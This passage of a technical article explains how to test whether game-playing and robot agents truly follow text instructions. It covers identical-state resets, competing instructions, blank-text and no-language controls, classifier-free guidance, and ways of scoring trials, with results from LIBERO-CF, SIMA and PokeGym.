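The method has other limits, most of which the team states. The simulator must return to exactly the recorded state at the takeover point. This required a lot of engineering in the Playhouse, and the team thinks it is probably not feasible outside simulation. The person giving instructions does nothing after the takeover, because the recorded responses would no longer fit what the agent does, so the method can't test conversations or tasks such as handing over an object. The tools and data are not public, so other researchers would have to build their own version.

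### Why identical starts still diverge

Even after a perfect reset, two trials with the same instruction soon diverge because of the agent's random choices. If two runs have a 99% chance of making the same choice at each decision, they have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of staying identical through 100 decisions, which is five seconds of play for Pixels2Play. If the chance of agreement at each decision is 95%, the chance of staying identical falls below 1%.

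Runs from the same save can produce very different results, as the Quake runs in Malyshau's study show. He marked a route through the level with 15 points, numbered 0 to 14, and recorded the highest-numbered point each run reached. From a save made 30 seconds into the level, five runs of Pixels2Play reached points 0, 4, 5, 6 and 7. From a save at 60 seconds, five runs reached points 6, 6, 7, 7 and 7. These runs lasted up to two minutes, far longer than the Doom trials, so they had more time to diverge. The game paused while the agent computed each action, so slow responses can't explain the spread.

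The Interactive Agents Team likewise attributes most of the variation between continuations to the agent's random choices, although the physics in the Playhouse isn't entirely repeatable.

A tester could remove this randomness by starting the agent's random draws from the same number, or seed, every time. With a deterministic game, all the trials under one instruction would then be identical, and five of them would provide no more evidence than one. It makes more sense to restore the game exactly, vary the agent's seed, and use the same list of seeds for each instruction. If the agent always picks its most probable action, changing the seed has no effect, so the starting state has to vary slightly instead. Ashok and colleagues do this in one of their training methods, where the system presses a few random buttons before the agent takes control. A tester could do the same, with the same sets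 of button presses for every instruction.

The game's timing is another source of variation. Many game engines measure how much time has passed since the last update and move everything accordingly, so the exact result depends on how busy the computer is. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) explains that if another process interrupts the engine, it may fit fewer physics updates into one cycle. A jump that cleared a ledge last time may then fall short. The paper recommends a fixed time step for the physics, fixed random seeds and a path-finding method that always breaks ties between routes in the same way. To measure how much variation remains, a tester can replay one recorded sequence of key presses several times, without the agent, and compare where the player ends up.

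The agent's computing time also matters in a real-time game, because the frame that prompted an action is out of date by the time the action arrives, and the delay varies between decisions. Malyshau timed the smallest Pixels2Play model at about 40 milliseconds per decision on one graphics card, and the model has to act every 50 milliseconds. That leaves about 10 milliseconds to capture the screen, prepare the image and send the key press. On a slower or busier computer, some decisions would come too late.

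This delay is more troublesome than the other kinds of variation because it can depend on the instruction. A longer instruction may take longer to process, and an agent that writes out its reasoning may reason longer about one instruction than another. The game then runs longer before the agent's first action under one instruction than under the other. An agent that ignored the content of the instructions could still produce different outcomes in the two sets of trials, and shuffling the order of the trials wouldn't help.

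### Pausing the game while the agent computes

Pausing the game during each computation removes this problem, because every action then applies to the frame it was computed from. It also removes the difference in speed between Pixels2Play with and without text, and allows tests of models that are too slow for live play. The Interactive Agents Team's largest agent, which was also its best, was too slow for live play.

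Not every game has a suitable pause function, so researchers often control the clock that the game reads. Magne and colleagues intercept the system clock, which lets them advance commercial games frame by frame without changing the games' code. They checked that constant pausing didn't disturb the physics. The method works only if a game takes its timing from that clock. *PlaySuite* (2026), a benchmark that freezes the clocks of browser games in a similar way, excludes 225 games because parts of them run in background processes that its method can't reliably pause. A tester should check for this, since enemies that keep moving during a "pause" would reintroduce the delay without the tester noticing.

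Pausing the game makes the test less realistic. An agent that needs six seconds to choose a move can play a fast game as if it reacted instantly, and it never has to act on an outdated frame. This has little effect on tests of whether the text affects the agent's choices, but it matters a great deal for steering an agent during live play, where a correct response may come too late.

Pausing the game can disrupt the timing of agents trained to allow for delay. Abi Raad and colleagues trained SIMA to predict actions for slightly after the frame it receives, to compensate for computation and network delays. In a paused game, these actions would arrive too early unless the tester kept the same delay in game time.

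Paused and live results are also hard to compare. Ouyang and colleagues tested four agent set-ups in a version of GameWorld that keeps running while the agent computes, with 2.4 to 6.4 seconds per step. Success rates were 15.6% to 17.1%, compared with 12.4% to 14.1% with pausing. The live rates were probably higher because each agent had the same number of actions in both versions, so the live games lasted much longer. Ouyang and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of scores for this reason. A same-state test run both ways should limit trials by game time, so that the agent has equally long to reach the door.

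*Realtime-Bench* (2026) offers a compromise for agents that write out their reasoning. Its "token clock" advances the game by a set amount for each token, or piece of text, that the model generates. The delay before an action is

Δt = n / (B · f),

where n is the number of tokens the model has generated, f is the number of frames it receives per second of game time, and B is the number of tokens that fit between two frames. With five frames a second and 20 tokens between frames, for example, 300 tokens of reasoning cost three seconds. The delay no longer depends on the hardware or the network, so other researchers can reproduce it, but long reasoning still has a price.

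An instruction that prompts more reasoning still causes a longer delay under the token clock. Running the same instructions from the same state with a full pause would show how much that delay matters. If the agent reaches the door under the full pause but not under the token clock, it can act on the instruction but takes too long.

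## Choosing the scene and the instructions

Once the game and the agent are both reset to the same state, the result depends on which state and instructions the tester chose. A poor choice can hide the effect of the instructions, even in an agent that follows them well.

### What the scene needs

A usable scene meets four conditions. At least two instructions are feasible within the time limit and with the items the player is carrying. The agent has the skill to carry out each of them. A tester can tell the outcomes apart. The agent doesn't already do the instructed tasks by default.

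Some invented numbers show how skill and default behaviour can hide an effect. Suppose an agent acts on the instruction in 60% of trials and falls back on its default behaviour in the rest. Let d be the chance that the default behaviour leads to a given target, and s the chance that the agent gets there when it tries. If it never reaches the target by accident while pursuing something else, then

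P(target | its own instruction) = 0.6s + 0.4d

P(target | a competing instruction) = 0.4d

P(target | no text) = d.

| Scene | d | s | No text | Own instruction | Competing instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several plausible targets | 20% | 90% | 20% | 62% | 8% |
| One obvious target | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 38% |
| Target too hard to reach | 0% | 5% | 0% | 3% | 0% |

The agent responds to text equally in all three scenes. Where the target is obvious, adding the instruction changes nothing, because the agent was going there anyway. A competing instruction still reveals the response by cutting the success rate from 95% to 38%. Where the target is too hard to reach, neither comparison shows much. Counting attempts as well as completions helps in that case, because an agent that sets off towards the target in 60% of trials is clearly responding, even if it rarely arrives.

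Lian and colleagues found the obvious-target problem in 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a robot simulation benchmark. A model trained with text succeeded in 47.8% of trials, and one trained without it succeeded in 44.6%. We can't tell from success rates on these tasks whether the first model responds strongly to text or hardly at all.

Skill is the hardest condition to check, because an agent that fails a competing instruction may be ignoring it or may be unable to carry it out. One solution is to choose targets that need the same movements. In a real-robot experiment, Fang and colleagues used cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, which have the same shape, so a robot that can lift one should be able to lift the others. The coffee-making task in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) recombines familiar colours and positions into new pairings, so the robot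 has practised every movement the task requires. According to the paper, this guarantees that any failure is a failure to follow the instruction. That claim is slightly too strong, since a robot could also have trouble recognising a familiar object in an unfamiliar place, but the design does rule out the most obvious alternative explanation, that the robot never practised the movements. In a game, two ammunition boxes at equal distances would serve the same purpose.

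Outcomes are easiest to tell apart when the targets lie in different directions, like the shotgun and the door in the Doom scene. "Collect wood" and "chop down the tree" make a bad pair because one action satisfies both. Two targets on the same path are also a bad pair, since the agent has to pass the nearer one to reach the other.

A tester can first run blank-text trials to find out the agent's default behaviour, then pick targets that the agent reaches sometimes but not usually. The choice should rest on those trials alone, because a tester who also tries out the instructions and keeps the scenes where they worked will overstate how well the agent follows them. The blank-text row in the final table needs fresh trials, because a scene chosen for its low default rate may have had a low rate in the first trials by chance.

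### Distractors and interruptions

Abi Raad and colleagues recommend scenes that allow a variety of actions, ideally with several instructions tested from the same starting state. For the commercial games, they chose tasks by combining a list of common English verbs with verbs that came up during play. The requests ranged from "turn left" to "take the pitchfork from the person shoveling hay", but a wide range of tasks doesn't mean that any one scene has competing instructions. *Game-TARS* (2025), for example, tested an agent on more than 800 Minecraft tasks, each with its own starting environment and a single instruction. This tests a broad range of skills, but it doesn't test different instructions in the same scene.

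Many tasks in SIMA's research environments also include distractors, which are objects the agent could plausibly use but shouldn't. If the agent interacts with one, the trial counts as an immediate failure, even if the agent might have completed the task later. If a room contains four objects that an agent ignoring the text is equally likely to approach, it will go to the right one first in about 25% of trials. Without this failure rule, it could keep trying objects until it reached the right one, and given enough time it would score close to 100%.

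The rule works only if the agent might plausibly go for the distractors. An agent that always goes for the red cube scores 100% on "lift the red cube", however many other objects are in the room. If the tester makes each of the four objects the target in turn, the same agent averages 25%. Recording which distractor the agent touched is also useful because it fills in the off-target cells of the prompt-by-outcome table.

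In many games, the player picks up an item by walking over it. If the ammunition lies between the player and the shotgun, an agent that walks straight to the shotgun as instructed will pick up the ammunition first and fail the test. The tester should choose a starting position from which the direct route to each target avoids the others.

Some of SIMA's tests interrupt one goal with another. This can show that an agent reached the first goal without relying much on the text, because a default behaviour that happens to match the first goal is unlikely to match the second as well. The second goal has to remain feasible after partial progress on the first, and the interruption should come at the same point in every interrupted trial. Other trials should continue past that point without a new instruction, so that the tester can tell whether the agent switched because of the instruction or would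 have left the old task anyway.

### LIBERO-CF

The most developed version of the test comes from simulated robots. In February 2026, Fang and colleagues released LIBERO-CF, a set of counterfactual instructions for the scene layouts of the LIBERO benchmark. It has 50 tasks in four groups:

- 15 tasks ask for objects that had only been part of the background in training.
- 10 tasks ask for a different object from the usual one.
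- 10 tasks have several steps and involve new targets.
- 15 tasks involve objects that the models had not seen when they were trained on LIBERO.

Each model attempted every task 50 times. The researchers recorded whether the gripper touched the named object, whether the robot completed the request, and whether it instead completed the task it had learnt for that scene. The table covers three widely used models.

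| Model | Success on usual instructions | Success on new instructions | Touched the newly named object | Completed the old task instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 0.4% | 4.7% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 9.6% | 28.8% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 13.2% | 30.8% | 60.9% |

A fourth model, X-VLA, completed 13.8% of the new requests and did the old task in 39.3% of trials. Its results varied widely between groups of tasks. It succeeded in 47.6% of trials on multi-step tasks and in none on tasks that asked for a different object. A tester who used only one of these groups would have reached a very different conclusion about the model.

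To measure how much the usual object contributed to the failures, the researchers removed it from the scenes in the first group and repeated the same new instructions. Success rose from 24.4% to 54.4% for π0.5 and from 1.1% to 14.4% for OpenVLA-OFT. Lack of skill can't explain many of π0.5's failures in the full scene, because the robot managed the same task once the usual object was gone. But the rise doesn't prove that the robot was using the instruction, because with fewer objects on the table, a robot that ignores the text is also more likely to pick up the right one.

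Another way to separate skill from response is to amplify the effect of the text. Fang and colleagues had the model compute its movement twice, once with the instruction (a₁) and once without (a₀), and then used

a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀).

Setting ω to 1 gives the ordinary model, and a larger ω exaggerates the difference the text makes. Raising ω to 1.5, with no further training, increased the share of trials in which π0.5 touched the named object from 30.8% to 40.5%, and reduced the share in which it did the old task from 60.9% to 43.5%. The text was therefore already influencing the robot in the right direction, but too weakly. SIMA applies a similar formula to its action scores, so anyone testing such an agent should report the setting and keep it the same for every instruction.

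The real-robot experiments show how much depends on the choice of instructions. For each scene, the researchers gave π0.5 twenty demonstrations of one task and, in most scenes, a single demonstration of each of two others. They then ran ten trials per instruction, with the objects in random positions. With the three drinks cans, the robot reached for the named can in 29 of 30 trials. In another scene, with three identical cups, it did far worse:

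| Instruction | Reached for middle cup | Reached for left cup | Reached for right cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the cup in the middle | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick up the cup on the left | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Pick up the cup on the right | 7 | 0 | 3 |

The middle column barely changes with the instruction, so the robot takes the middle cup mostly out of habit. The cans and the cups require much the same skill, but the robot could use the name of a drink and made little use of "left" and "right". A test with only one of these scenes would have missed this difference.

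In another scene, the usual task was to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When the instruction mentioned only the apple, π0.5 often added the banana anyway. A partial request like this is also an easy competing instruction to write for games. In a maze with three buttons, for example, the tester could ask the agent to press the first button and then stop.

### Adding objects until the text matters

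Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, approached the problem through training. They use the same measure as Lian and colleagues, the information that the instruction adds once the scene is known, but give a lower limit for it instead of an upper one:

I(a; l | o) ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | l, o).

Here c is a simple command that describes the action, such as "move the corn to the plate". The right-hand side is large when the same scene occurs with many different commands and each instruction makes clear which one applies. If four commands were equally common and each instruction fully determined its command, the right-hand side would be two bits. The researchers call the link between this formula and their method heuristic.

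The method adds alternative endings to existing recordings. For a recording of a robot putting corn in a pot, a vision-language model might propose "put the corn on the plate" instead. Another model that can already follow simple commands then generates the movements. This produced about 500,000 new pairs of instructions and actions from 60,000 recordings.

Glossop and colleagues compared a robot model trained on this data with a standard one on six tasks, with ten trials per task. When only the relevant objects were present, the standard model succeeded in 32 of 60 trials and the new one in 35. With distractors, the standard model succeeded in only 19. The printed total for the new model was still 35, although its scores for the six tasks add up to 32. Its success rate with distractors was therefore about 1.7 or 1.8 times the standard model's, which the researchers describe as double.

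Their explanation is that the robot could infer the task from the picture until the distractors made several tasks plausible. Clutter can also make an object harder to see or grasp, but that alone would presumably have hurt both models, and the new model's performance barely dropped. With distractors, the standard model succeeded in 0 of 10 trials when told to put a mushroom in the pot, 0 of 10 for the cloth and 8 of 10 for the plate. It may have tended to put the mushroom on the plate whatever the instruction. Recording where the mushroom ended up in the failed trials would have shown whether it did.

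### From robot arms to games

The design of these tests works well for game-playing agents. Game scenes suggest tasks too, so testers need to use competing requests, include distractors and record what the agent does when it doesn't follow the instruction.

Game agents may not fail as badly as the robot models in LIBERO-CF. Those models had trained on a small set of tasks in the same scenes used to test them, which builds a strong habit. A game agent learns from many players who do different things, and in the Doom scene the agent's default behaviour favoured neither target. But every player of a linear shooter sees the same corridors and usually has one sensible way forward, so some game scenes could produce habits as strong as those of the robots.

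Scenes are also harder to arrange in games. A researcher can put another can on the table, but someone testing an agent in a commercial game usually has to search for a state that already contains two suitable targets. Doom and Quake are exceptions because both have level editors. Game targets may also be out of view, behind a locked door or guarded by an enemy, so two instructions that look equally easy may require very different skills.

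Fixed game levels also make it likely that an agent will respond to the text but not to what it describes. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), researchers moved the object named in the instruction. π0.5 reached it in only 22.0% of trials and mostly made the movement paired with the instruction in training, even though its internal attention to the name followed the object to its new place. A Doom agent could likewise have learnt to turn left on reading "shotgun" because the gun always lies to the left of the entrance. It would pass a same-state test from that entrance, but repeating the test from a checkpoint facing the other way, with the gun on the right, would expose the shortcut.

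### Different ways to change the text

So far the competing instructions have had different goals. Testers also change the text in other ways, and the expected result depends on the change. The examples below start from "pick up the shotgun".

| Change | Example | What an agent that follows instructions should do |
|---|---|---|
| Different goal | "Proceed to the red-cross door" | Go to the door instead |
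| Paraphrase | "Grab the shotgun" | Pick it up about as often |
| More detail | "Pick up the shotgun on the floor to your left" | Pick it up at least as often |
| Negation | "Leave the shotgun where it is" | Pick it up less often than with no text |
| Irrelevant text | "xxx" | Show roughly its default behaviour |

An agent that ignores text passes the paraphrase test, so a steady score across wordings is evidence of instruction following only if the agent also behaves differently when given a different goal. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) warns that a single "language robustness" score would depend heavily on which kind of change was made to the instructions.

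*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff, 2026) compared five kinds of change to the instruction by tracing their effects inside two robot models. Both models reacted strongly to empty text and to changed directions, but little to rephrasing or to the name of an object that wasn't there. A weak reaction to rephrasing is desirable, but the same reaction to a missing object suggests that the models weren't checking the name against the scene.

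Even so, changing a single noun can make an agent fail. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that π0.5 turned on a stove in 100% of trials when told to "switch on the stove" and in 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". This is compatible with Wulff's result, since a model can tolerate most rewordings and still fail badly on a few. Watts and Cui also found that better wording alone nearly closed a 21-point gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks, so an agent that seems to lack a skill may only need a different wording. Testers can write several wordings for each goal in advance and report the results for all of them, because picking the best wording afterwards would overstate the agent's ability.

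Negative instructions are harder to score, because "don't pick up the shotgun" leaves open what the agent should do. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026) solves this by giving each negative instruction a set of allowed actions and one forbidden action. For "place any food except the chips on the plate", the hamburger and the fries are allowed and the chips are forbidden. Unlike other tests, a negation test also needs a scene where the agent usually does the forbidden thing when it has no text, because otherwise the instruction has nothing to prevent.

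Robot models can fail this test completely. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) tested π0.5 with "do not" in front of the usual instruction. The model still completed the task in 29 of 30 trials, compared with 26 of 30 under the ordinary wording. It apparently ignored "do not" and responded to the familiar words, the familiar scene or both.

Irrelevant text shows how much the agent does without a usable instruction. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) replaced the instruction with "xxx" or random letters, and a robot still picked up the salad dressing as it had in training. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". π0 still succeeded in 43.4% of trials in the part of LIBERO that varies the objects, but in 2.2% in the part where several tasks share a scene.

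A large drop in performance under a nonsense prompt is harder to interpret. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that SmolVLA, another robot model, fell from 89.2% to 0% when it received an uninformative prompt. The model may have needed the instruction to identify the task, or the unfamiliar input may have disrupted its behavior. Using a familiar but unrelated request makes the second explanation less likely.

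### The same goal in more or less detail

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PokeGym*, wrote instructions at three levels of detail for each of ten quests in a commercial game, Pokémon Legends: Z-A. In one quest, the Goal-Only version is just "Locate and talk to the hotel owner". The Step-Guided version first tells the agent to go through the door of the house, and the Visual-Guided version adds that the owner is behind the reception desk. Trials start from prepared save files, and a separate program checks for success by reading the game's memory.

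The researchers tested eight general-purpose vision-language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, with five trials per task. The averages over the eight models are as follows:

| Type of quest | Visual-Guided | Step-Guided | Goal-Only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 41.9% | 42.5% | 41.3% |
| Interaction | 70.8% | 66.7% | 75.8% |
| Mixed | 46.7% | 43.3% | 25.8% |
| Average of the three types | 53.1% | 50.8% | 47.6% |

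The level of detail in the instructions made little difference to navigation, and interaction scores were highest with the least detailed instructions. The overall decline comes from the mixed quests, which have several stages and combine different skills. Without a list of steps, the models had to infer their order, and success fell by nearly half.

Individual models varied much more. Gemini-3-Pro scored 44.5% with visual details, 74.4% with steps alone and 57.2% with only the goal, while Qwen3.5-122B scored 60.0%, 37.2% and 46.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the visual details distracted Gemini and that Qwen depended on them. Both explanations are possible, but neither explains why Qwen scored higher with only the goal than with steps alone, and each score is based on only 50 trials spread over ten quests.

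These results suggest that two competing instructions should contain similar amounts of detail. If "pick up the shotgun on the floor to your left" works better than "proceed to the door", the extra detail may be the reason.

PokeGym gives all three versions of an instruction the same goal, so it doesn't test whether a person can steer the agent somewhere else. An agent that ignored the text and followed the game's own cues would score about the same with all three. Adding a different goal should be fairly easy. The checking program already compares the player's coordinates with a target area, so a tester could load an existing save, ask the agent to go to another building and define a second target area there.

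## Comparing with an agent that receives no text

Researchers also compare an agent given an instruction with one given none. They can run the same model without text, as in the blank-text trials in Doom and Quake, or use a separate model, called a no-language agent. The two controls measure different things and fail in different ways, though people easily confuse them.

### What each control measures

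The blank-text condition keeps the model the same, so the difference between trials with and without text is the effect of adding the text.

A no-language agent trained on the same recordings shows how well a model can do the tasks from the picture alone. Its score is mostly a measure of the tasks, because a high score means a model can work out what to do from the scenes. Success on those tasks is then poor evidence that any agent follows instructions.

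In theory, the two controls can give the same answer. Suppose developers hide the instruction in a random tenth of the training examples. On those examples the model sees only the scene o, and its best prediction averages over the instructions l that go with that scene:

P(a | o) = Σₗ P(l | o) · P(a | o, l).

An agent that receives no text has the same best prediction as a text-conditioned agent given a blank instruction, so with enough training the two would behave alike. Real models can be far from this ideal, especially if their training included few or no blank instructions.

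The table shows success rates without text on the four parts of LIBERO. The first row is a model that Lian and colleagues trained without language. The other rows are models that were trained with text, which Fang and colleagues tested without it. When given text, those models scored between 85% and 99% on every part, as did the text-trained counterpart of the first model.

| Model | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
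|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-language model | 90.2% | 99.6% | 86.0% | 9.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, blank text | 83.2% | 98.2% | 85.0% | 10.0% |
| π0.5, blank text | 68.2% | 56.6% | 71.6% | 10.2% |
| π0, blank text | 28.0% | 26.8% | 15.6% | 3.4% |

In the Goal part, several tasks share a scene, and every model does badly without text. In the other three parts, the no-language model succeeds in at least 86% of trials, so the picture contains enough information for most of the tasks. But π0 succeeds in fewer than 30% of trials in each of those parts when it receives no text. A tester who saw only the π0 row would wrongly conclude that these tasks depend heavily on text. Either π0 learnt to rely on text that it didn't need, or the empty input disrupted it.

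Results for a single model can also vary between studies. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports 31.6% for π0.5 on the Object part with blank text, while Fang and colleagues found 56.6%. The two groups may have used different versions of the model or removed the text differently. In the trials behind the lower figure, every attempt at a given task began from the same starting state.

Developers can get an agent used to blank text by including it in training. *STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) hid the goal 10% of the time while training a Minecraft agent. The robot model in *Habilis-β* (2026) learns a placeholder for missing text, as Pixels2Play does.

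A tester who retrains a model to get a cleaner blank-text condition may end up testing a different agent. When Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 further with instructions randomly removed, the robot became much worse at following them. On one group of their LIBERO-CF tasks, it touched the named object in 9.5% of trials, compared with 39.3% for the ordinary model.

A common blank is also a problem when the unlabelled frames aren't a random sample. Labels in the Pixels2Play data skip frequent events such as shooting, so with blank text the agent may shoot more and pursue objectives less than the players did overall.

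### SIMA's no-language agent

An agent trained without text never receives a prompt, so a blank one can't disrupt its behavior. But besides being unable to follow instructions, it may be less skilled than the text-conditioned agent. Abi Raad and colleagues cite several studies in which learning language helped agents learn useful concepts, even for tasks that didn't require language.

The 2024 evaluation of the first SIMA compared the main agent with a no-language agent in seven games and research environments. The no-language agent did far worse in every one. A permutation test for each environment repeatedly shuffled the agents' task scores and counted how often chance produced an equally large gap. The probability of such a gap arising by chance was below 0.001 in all seven environments.

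The permutation tests make it unlikely that the gap is an accident of which tasks the team chose. They can't rule out an unlucky training run, because the team trained the no-language agent only once, compared with three times for SIMA. The team also trained versions of SIMA that each left out one environment, then tested them in that environment. These agents almost always beat the no-language agent there despite having had no practice acting in it, which makes poor skill a less likely explanation for the gap.

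In the No Man's Sky comparison with expert players, SIMA scored 34% and the no-language agent 11%. The judges didn't know that some of the players were human. The tasks included "walk forward", which an agent might well do without being asked, so it isn't surprising that the no-language agent scored above zero. Even if 11 of SIMA's 34 percentage points came from tasks like that, the scene alone would not explain the other two-thirds of its successes.

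Abi Raad and colleagues conclude from the no-language agent's poor results that SIMA uses language and that the evaluation tasks require it. The first conclusion depends on the second. If plausible behaviour were enough to complete the tasks, the no-language agent should have completed many of them. Since it didn't, SIMA must have got the missing information from the text. This reasoning is convincing if the two agents have similar skills. It applies to the tasks on average, so an agent could still complete some of them without reading the instruction.

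One way to keep the skills similar is to build the text-conditioned agent from the no-language one. In *CrafterDojo*, Park, Cho and Ahn (2025) did this for Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. They trained an agent on recorded play without text, then trained it further to pursue instructed goals. They compared the two versions on six tasks, such as making a stone sword, with 100 attempts at each. Both started with the necessary materials and had only ten steps, which left little time to complete the task by accident.

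The instructed version succeeded nearly every time, while the original did poorly. The extra training may have improved the agent's crafting skill as well as its response to text. A tester could check whether it follows the text by giving it the materials for a stone sword and asking for a wooden one. If the agent still made the stone sword, its success on the original task would not be evidence that it was following the instruction.

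### When the gap is small

The gap was much smaller in the RoboCasa comparison by Lian and colleagues, where a robot model scored 47.8% when trained with text and 44.6% without it. The 47.8% came from another project's published results, so differences in set-up could explain part of the gap. If both figures come from 50 trials per task, the standard error of the difference is about two percentage points, so chance could also explain much of it. Four model designs that received text scored between 39.0% and 48.8% on the same tasks, and the model without text scored higher than two of them.

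On the LIBERO Goal tasks, a model of the same design scored 97.4% with text, while the no-language version scored 9.8%. The design can evidently use text when a task requires it, which is a reason to doubt that the model ignores its instructions.

The small gap on RoboCasa therefore shows a weakness in the benchmark as well as in the model. When the scene reveals what to do, an agent that ignores every instruction will score the same as an equally skilled agent that follows them all.

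Another experiment shows that a model's need for text can depend on the scenes. Lian and colleagues trained models with and without text on two large collections of real robot recordings. The training loss was 0.08 with text and 0.13 without. They call these losses comparable, although the loss without text is about 60% higher.

They then tested the models in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the recordings. The model without text almost never succeeded, while a model of the same design trained with text succeeded in 55.2% of trials. The researchers suggest that the model without text had learnt to recognise tasks from incidental details such as the lighting, which no longer indicated the task in the simulator. A game tester should therefore run the no-language agent in the same scenes as the text-conditioned agent, because its training loss or its success in other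 scenes may be misleading.

A large gap doesn't show that an agent understands sentences, either. In *TurboVLA* (2026), removing language from another robot model lowered its average success on LIBERO from 97.6% to 68.5%. Replacing each instruction with a learnt code for the task, much like a task number, raised the average to 96.6%. The model needed to know which task to do, but the code identified the task almost as well as a sentence did. Paraphrases and new requests are better tests of whether an agent can use the words.

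### Classifier-free guidance

The method that Fang and colleagues used to amplify the effect of the text on π0.5 is based on classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ACG*, write the technique in terms of action probabilities:

π_λ(a) ∝ π(a | o, l) · [π(a | o, l) / π(a | o, ∅)]^λ.

The number λ is the guidance strength. At λ = 0, the agent behaves as it normally would with the instruction. At higher values, it favours actions that the instruction has made more likely. SIMA does the equivalent with logits, the scores from which a model calculates its probabilities:

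guided score = score with text + λ × (score with text − score without text).

Suppose an agent in the Doom scene can turn left towards the shotgun or right towards the door. Without text, it turns left with a probability of 20%. The instruction "pick up the shotgun" raises this to 40%, so the agent responds to the text but still usually turns right. With λ = 1, the weight for turning left is 0.4 × (0.4 / 0.2) = 0.8, and the weight for turning right is 0.6 × (0.6 / 0.8) = 0.45. Dividing each weight by their total gives probabilities of 64% and 36%. Other strengths give:

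| λ | Turns left | Turns right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 64% | 36% |
| 2 | 83% | 17% |
| 4 | 97% | 3% |

If the text had no effect on the probabilities, the ratio in the formula would be 1 for both actions and guidance would change nothing. But guidance amplifies any difference between the two calculations. If a blank instruction disrupts the model, guidance pushes the agent away from the resulting behaviour, which may improve its play without making it more responsive to the instruction's content. Ruling this out still requires testing competing instructions at the same λ.

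SIMA used guidance in the comparisons described above, while the no-language agent had no text to amplify. To separate the effect of guidance from that of the text, Abi Raad and colleagues also ran SIMA without guidance (λ = 0) in three research environments (Construction Lab, Playhouse and WorldLab). It did noticeably worse than with guidance but significantly better than the no-language agent. SIMA was therefore using the text even without guidance, and guidance strengthened the effect. This comparison doesn't show how much guidance helped in the commercial games.

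Lifshitz and colleagues found that their Minecraft agent often fell back on its default behaviour when given a goal. With guidance, it collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as it did without guidance (λ = 0). It performed best with λ between about 5 and 7, and worse at higher values.

Guidance has helped less in some recent robot experiments. In *CogACT2* (2026), it raised success from 70.7% to 74.0% in simulated scenes with random variations and barely changed it in plain ones. Park and colleagues measured a rise from 32.6% to 35.0% on RoboCasa, only slightly more than the variation between their repeated runs. They warn that guidance can be unstable in robot models because small changes in wording can greatly change the actions. *Habilis-β* reports that strong guidance can also make a robot move too aggressively.

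The choice of control also matters for guidance. When Fang and colleagues used a separately trained no-language model as the control, the robot touched the named object in 46.3% of LIBERO-CF trials, compared with 40.5% when they used π0.5 with its text removed. Both versions of guidance took about 1.6 times as long to choose each batch of actions, which could make an agent too slow for a real-time game.

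Reports of same-state tests need to include the guidance strength, because the same model can seem to barely respond to text at one setting and respond strongly at another. They should also give the formula, since researchers number the settings differently. Fang and colleagues use ω, which equals 1 + λ, so their setting of 1.5 for π0.5 corresponds to λ = 0.5.

It is best to test the agent at λ = 0 and at the strength people will use in play, and to choose that strength before seeing the test results. If the calculation without text uses the same model, the blank-text trials don't need to be repeated at each strength, because the two calculations are identical when there is no instruction, so λ has no effect on the agent's choices.

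## Deciding whether the instruction was followed

Every number in a prompt-by-outcome table depends on a decision about what happened in a trial. The decision is easy when the agent picks up a shotgun. It is harder with an instruction such as "make a pile of rocks to mark this spot", an example from Abi Raad and colleagues, because a game is unlikely to keep a record of that. Testers have six main ways to score a trial:

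| Method | What it reads | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game state | Positions, inventory and events in the game's memory | Very low per trial, once the tester has access | Counts accidental successes |
| On-screen text | Messages and menus, through text-recognition software | Low per trial, but someone has to write each check | Text appears by accident, or an event produces no text |
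| Pixel and key-press rules | Colours on the screen and the agent's own inputs | Low per trial, but someone has to write each rule | A key press shows an attempt, which may have failed |
| Human raters | Video of the trial | Highest | Raters disagree or see what they expect |
| Similarity score | Vectors that summarise the video and the instruction | Low | Confuses activities that look alike |
| Vision-language model | Frames sampled from the video | Lower than human raters | Misses brief or hidden events |

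### Automatic checks

When testers can read the game's internal state, it is the most reliable evidence of whether the agent followed the instruction. In the research environments that Abi Raad and colleagues use, a program can check directly whether the agent has lifted the green cube. Commercial games rarely expose this information.

Even an exact measurement can differ slightly from what the tester wants to know. In Minecraft, Lifshitz and colleagues recorded the most logs, seeds and dirt blocks their agent held at any one time, and its greatest horizontal distance from the starting point. An agent that collects five logs, turns them into planks and collects five more has collected ten logs, but its highest count is five. An agent that walks away and comes back gets the same distance score as one that walks just as far and stays there.

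Abi Raad and colleagues scored tasks in No Man's Sky and Valheim with software that reads the messages on the screen. Both games display a lot of text, so this works for tasks such as "mine carbon" and "collect wood". It can't score tasks that don't trigger a message. *SIMA 2* extends the method to eight commercial games and adds rules based on pixel colours and the agent's inputs.

In a same-state test, the two targets may need different checks. A game might display a message when the player picks up a gun but nothing when the player walks up to a door. The tester would then measure one outcome more accurately than the other, so comparing counts within a column of the table is safer than comparing them across columns.

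### Human raters

People can score almost any task from a video. Abi Raad and colleagues used judges who had played the game in question for at least 16 hours, and usually collected five ratings per video. If each judge were right 85% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority of five would be right about 97% of the time. The real gain is probably smaller, because an ambiguous instruction can mislead all five judges in the same way.

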